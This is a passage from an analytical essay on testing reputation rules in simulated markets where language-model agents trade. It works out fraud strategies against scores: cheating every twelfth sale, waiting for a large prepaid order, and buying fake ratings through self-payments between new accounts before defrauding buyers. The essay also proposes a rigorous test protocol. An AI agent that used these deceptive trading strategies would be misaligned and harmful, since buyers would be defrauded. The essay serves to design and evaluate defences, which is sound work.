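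The four-step procedure shows whether one in twelve is the best a cheat can do against the score with forgetting. Let D be the price of the next order and let honest work cost 40% of it, as Tern's reports do. The value of a state is the average, over the orders that may arrive, of the larger of

- 0.6D + βV(0.9s) (deliver)
- D + βV(0.9s + 1) (cheat)

where V is zero once s passes 1.4, because nobody buys from the seller any more.

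If every order is worth $10 and β is above 0.4, the seller's best plan is to cheat whenever the score will still be at least 0.8 afterwards. Delaying a fraud never makes room for an extra one, because an earlier bad rating has more time to fade. Starting from a perfect record, the seller cheats on sales 1, 10 and 22, and on every twelfth sale after that. At β = 0.99 per sale, this plan is worth about $636, compared with $600 for honesty.

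The market never collapses, so a simulation that tested only for collapse would record a success. A gain of 6% also sounds tolerable, and the buyers still do well on average. Over twelve sales, they gain $66 on the genuine reports and lose $10 on the fake one.

Larger orders change the result. Suppose one order in every twelve is for a hundred reports at $1,000. Honest work earns $666 over the twelve sales. A seller that fakes only the large order earns $1,066, or 60% more, and its score follows the same path as before. By a rough calculation, such a seller should not cheat the $10 buyers unless large orders are rarer than about one in a thousand, because cheating one could prevent it from faking a large order during the next several sales. The most profitable plan, which nobody had to script, is then to cooperate until a large order arrives.

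### Five runs without a collapse

A simulation contains chance events, such as which buyer meets which seller, so researchers repeat it. If a market collapses in a fraction p of all possible runs, the probability of seeing no collapse in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

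| Runs without a collapse | Highest collapse rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Five clean runs could therefore come from a market that fails almost half the time. Ng and Shen base their conclusion that their mediated market was "bent but not broken" on one run of each version of the attack. Their 200 rounds aren't 200 independent trials, because each round starts from the outcome of the previous one and all the agents traded in the same market.

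Comparing averages has a similar limit. Suppose two rules are each simulated five times, and the number of frauds per run has a standard deviation of 7.5 under both. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is then about 11 frauds, so a drop in the average from 20 to 12 could be due to chance.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Although three hundred runs against a seller that cheats at random provide a great deal of evidence about that seller, they provide very little about one that waits for a $1,000 order before cheating.

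### Four assumptions that can decide the result

If agents know which round is the last, cheating in that round results from the simulation's schedule. ART hid the end date, which helps, but a short run can still end before a patient bot defects. If a large order has a 1% chance of arriving each week, about 60% of 50-week runs won't contain one, and a bot waiting for one will look honest throughout. Giving the run a small fixed probability of ending after each round prevents agents from planning around a final date.

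Ng and Shen ran attackers and honest traders on the same language model, and *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* did the same with buyers and sellers. An attack that fails when both sides use the same model may succeed when the attacker uses a stronger one, and agents built on the same model may all miss the same warning sign. As a partial check on the second study, an earlier experiment that it cites found that warrants also reduced cheating by language-model sellers when the buyers were people. A fuller check would pair each attacking model with each buying model and report the results for every combination.

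Whether an attack is profitable in a simulation can depend on the costs the simulation assumes. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, honest sellers spent 75% of the price on the goods, so a fraud earned four times as much as an honest sale. Tern spends only 40%. Buyers in the simulation chose sellers by score, so a lower cost wouldn't have changed who sold what, and one can recalculate the profits from the published sales. At Tern's cost, sellers that were never honest would have earned 95% of an honest seller's profit against the beta score, instead of 229%. Those that cheated only on large sales would have earned about 90% instead of 126%. The combined attack would still have paid, at about 147%. Two of the four attacks that beat the beta score therefore succeeded only because of the assumed cost.

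Taking payoffs from data doesn't necessarily solve this. Yamamoto and Hayashi estimated what data buyers care about from 500 users of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Kaggle's records contain no purchases, so they treated a vote for a dataset as a purchase. It would be more useful to report the range of costs, fees and order sizes over which a rule keeps cheating unprofitable.

Attackers in the mediated barter market could not take new names, and the one-in-twelve calculation also left out this option. Under that rule, a new name scores 0.5, so buyers refuse it, but four good ratings raise its score to 0.82. The operator can supply those ratings with four payments between its own wallets, at a cost of about one cent, then cheat its first real buyer for $10 and drop the name. If buyers follow the rule and a name costs a few cents, the operator earns almost $10 per real buyer,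 compared with $6 for honest work. Allowing new names therefore changes the operator's best plan from cheating one buyer in twelve to cheating every buyer.

### Finding a failure and ruling one out

One profitable attack is enough to show that a rule fails under the simulated conditions. Kerr and Cohen point out that their results provide "existential evidence only", because a failed attack doesn't show that the rule is robust. The attack may simply have been a poor one.

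Simulations can also compare two rules under the same conditions, if the attacker has an equal chance to adapt to each. If a team develops an attack on rule A and then tries it on rule B, rule B will probably look better even if it is no stronger, because nobody has looked for its weak points. In a fair comparison, the team searches for the best attack on each rule separately, using the same amount of computing for both.

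Ruling out attacks requires a proof, which covers only the attacks in its model. Salehi-Abari and White analysed a score called AER, in which each fraud permanently increases the penalty for the next one and reduces the reward for good conduct. They proved that a seller needs more good deals to recover after each successive fraud. With one of their sets of starting values, their formula gives 4 good deals to recover from the first fraud, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four.

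This defeats the one-in-twelve cycle, but the theorem doesn't cover a seller that drops its name after the second fraud, or one that fakes a single $1,000 order and leaves. The defense also hurts honest sellers. One that accidentally disappoints a buyer once every 20 sales could not fully recover after its fourth mistake, and would then also have a reason to take a new name.

### A test for bots that cooperate first

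An informative test would give a patient cheat everything it needs and measure whether it still earns less than an honest seller.

1. Sellers with better records get more business, and order sizes vary. A few orders are large and prepaid. Buyers discover frauds after a realistic delay, and a known share of ratings are wrong.
2. Each run ends at random, and most runs last long enough to matter. If a large order has a 1% chance of arriving each week, a run needs about 300 weeks for a 95% chance of containing at least one.
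3. In addition to delivering or cheating, an attacker can open new accounts at a stated price, run several at once, trade with itself, and sell a name. If the rule includes complaints, appeals or stakes, the attacker can use those too.
4. Every rule faces a random cheat, several scripts, a learner and a best-response attacker. At least one attacker runs on a stronger language model than the buyers do. The researchers search for the best attack on each rule separately and publish the attacks that failed.
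5. The same attackers also trade in a market with no rule at all, and another set of runs has no attackers. Without these runs, nobody can tell how much the rule prevented or what it cost honest traders.
6. The main result is the attacker's profit minus what the same operator would have earned honestly, including profits from its first fraud and all its accounts. The report also gives the largest loss to a single buyer, the income of honest newcomers, and the number of honest sellers that the rule punished.
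7. The researchers decide before they start what counts as a failure. To claim that a given attack succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs, they need about 300 clean runs against it.

Hundreds of long runs with language models would be expensive. Simple programs can replace the models in most runs, because a best-response attacker needs only a table of the best action in each state. The researchers can then give that table to a language-model seller and use fewer runs to check whether language-model buyers react as the simple programs did.

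Finally, the team could freeze the rule, publish it and pay outsiders for any strategy that earns more than honest behavior. The reward should exceed what the strategy would earn in the real market, since otherwise someone who finds one would earn more by keeping it secret and using it.
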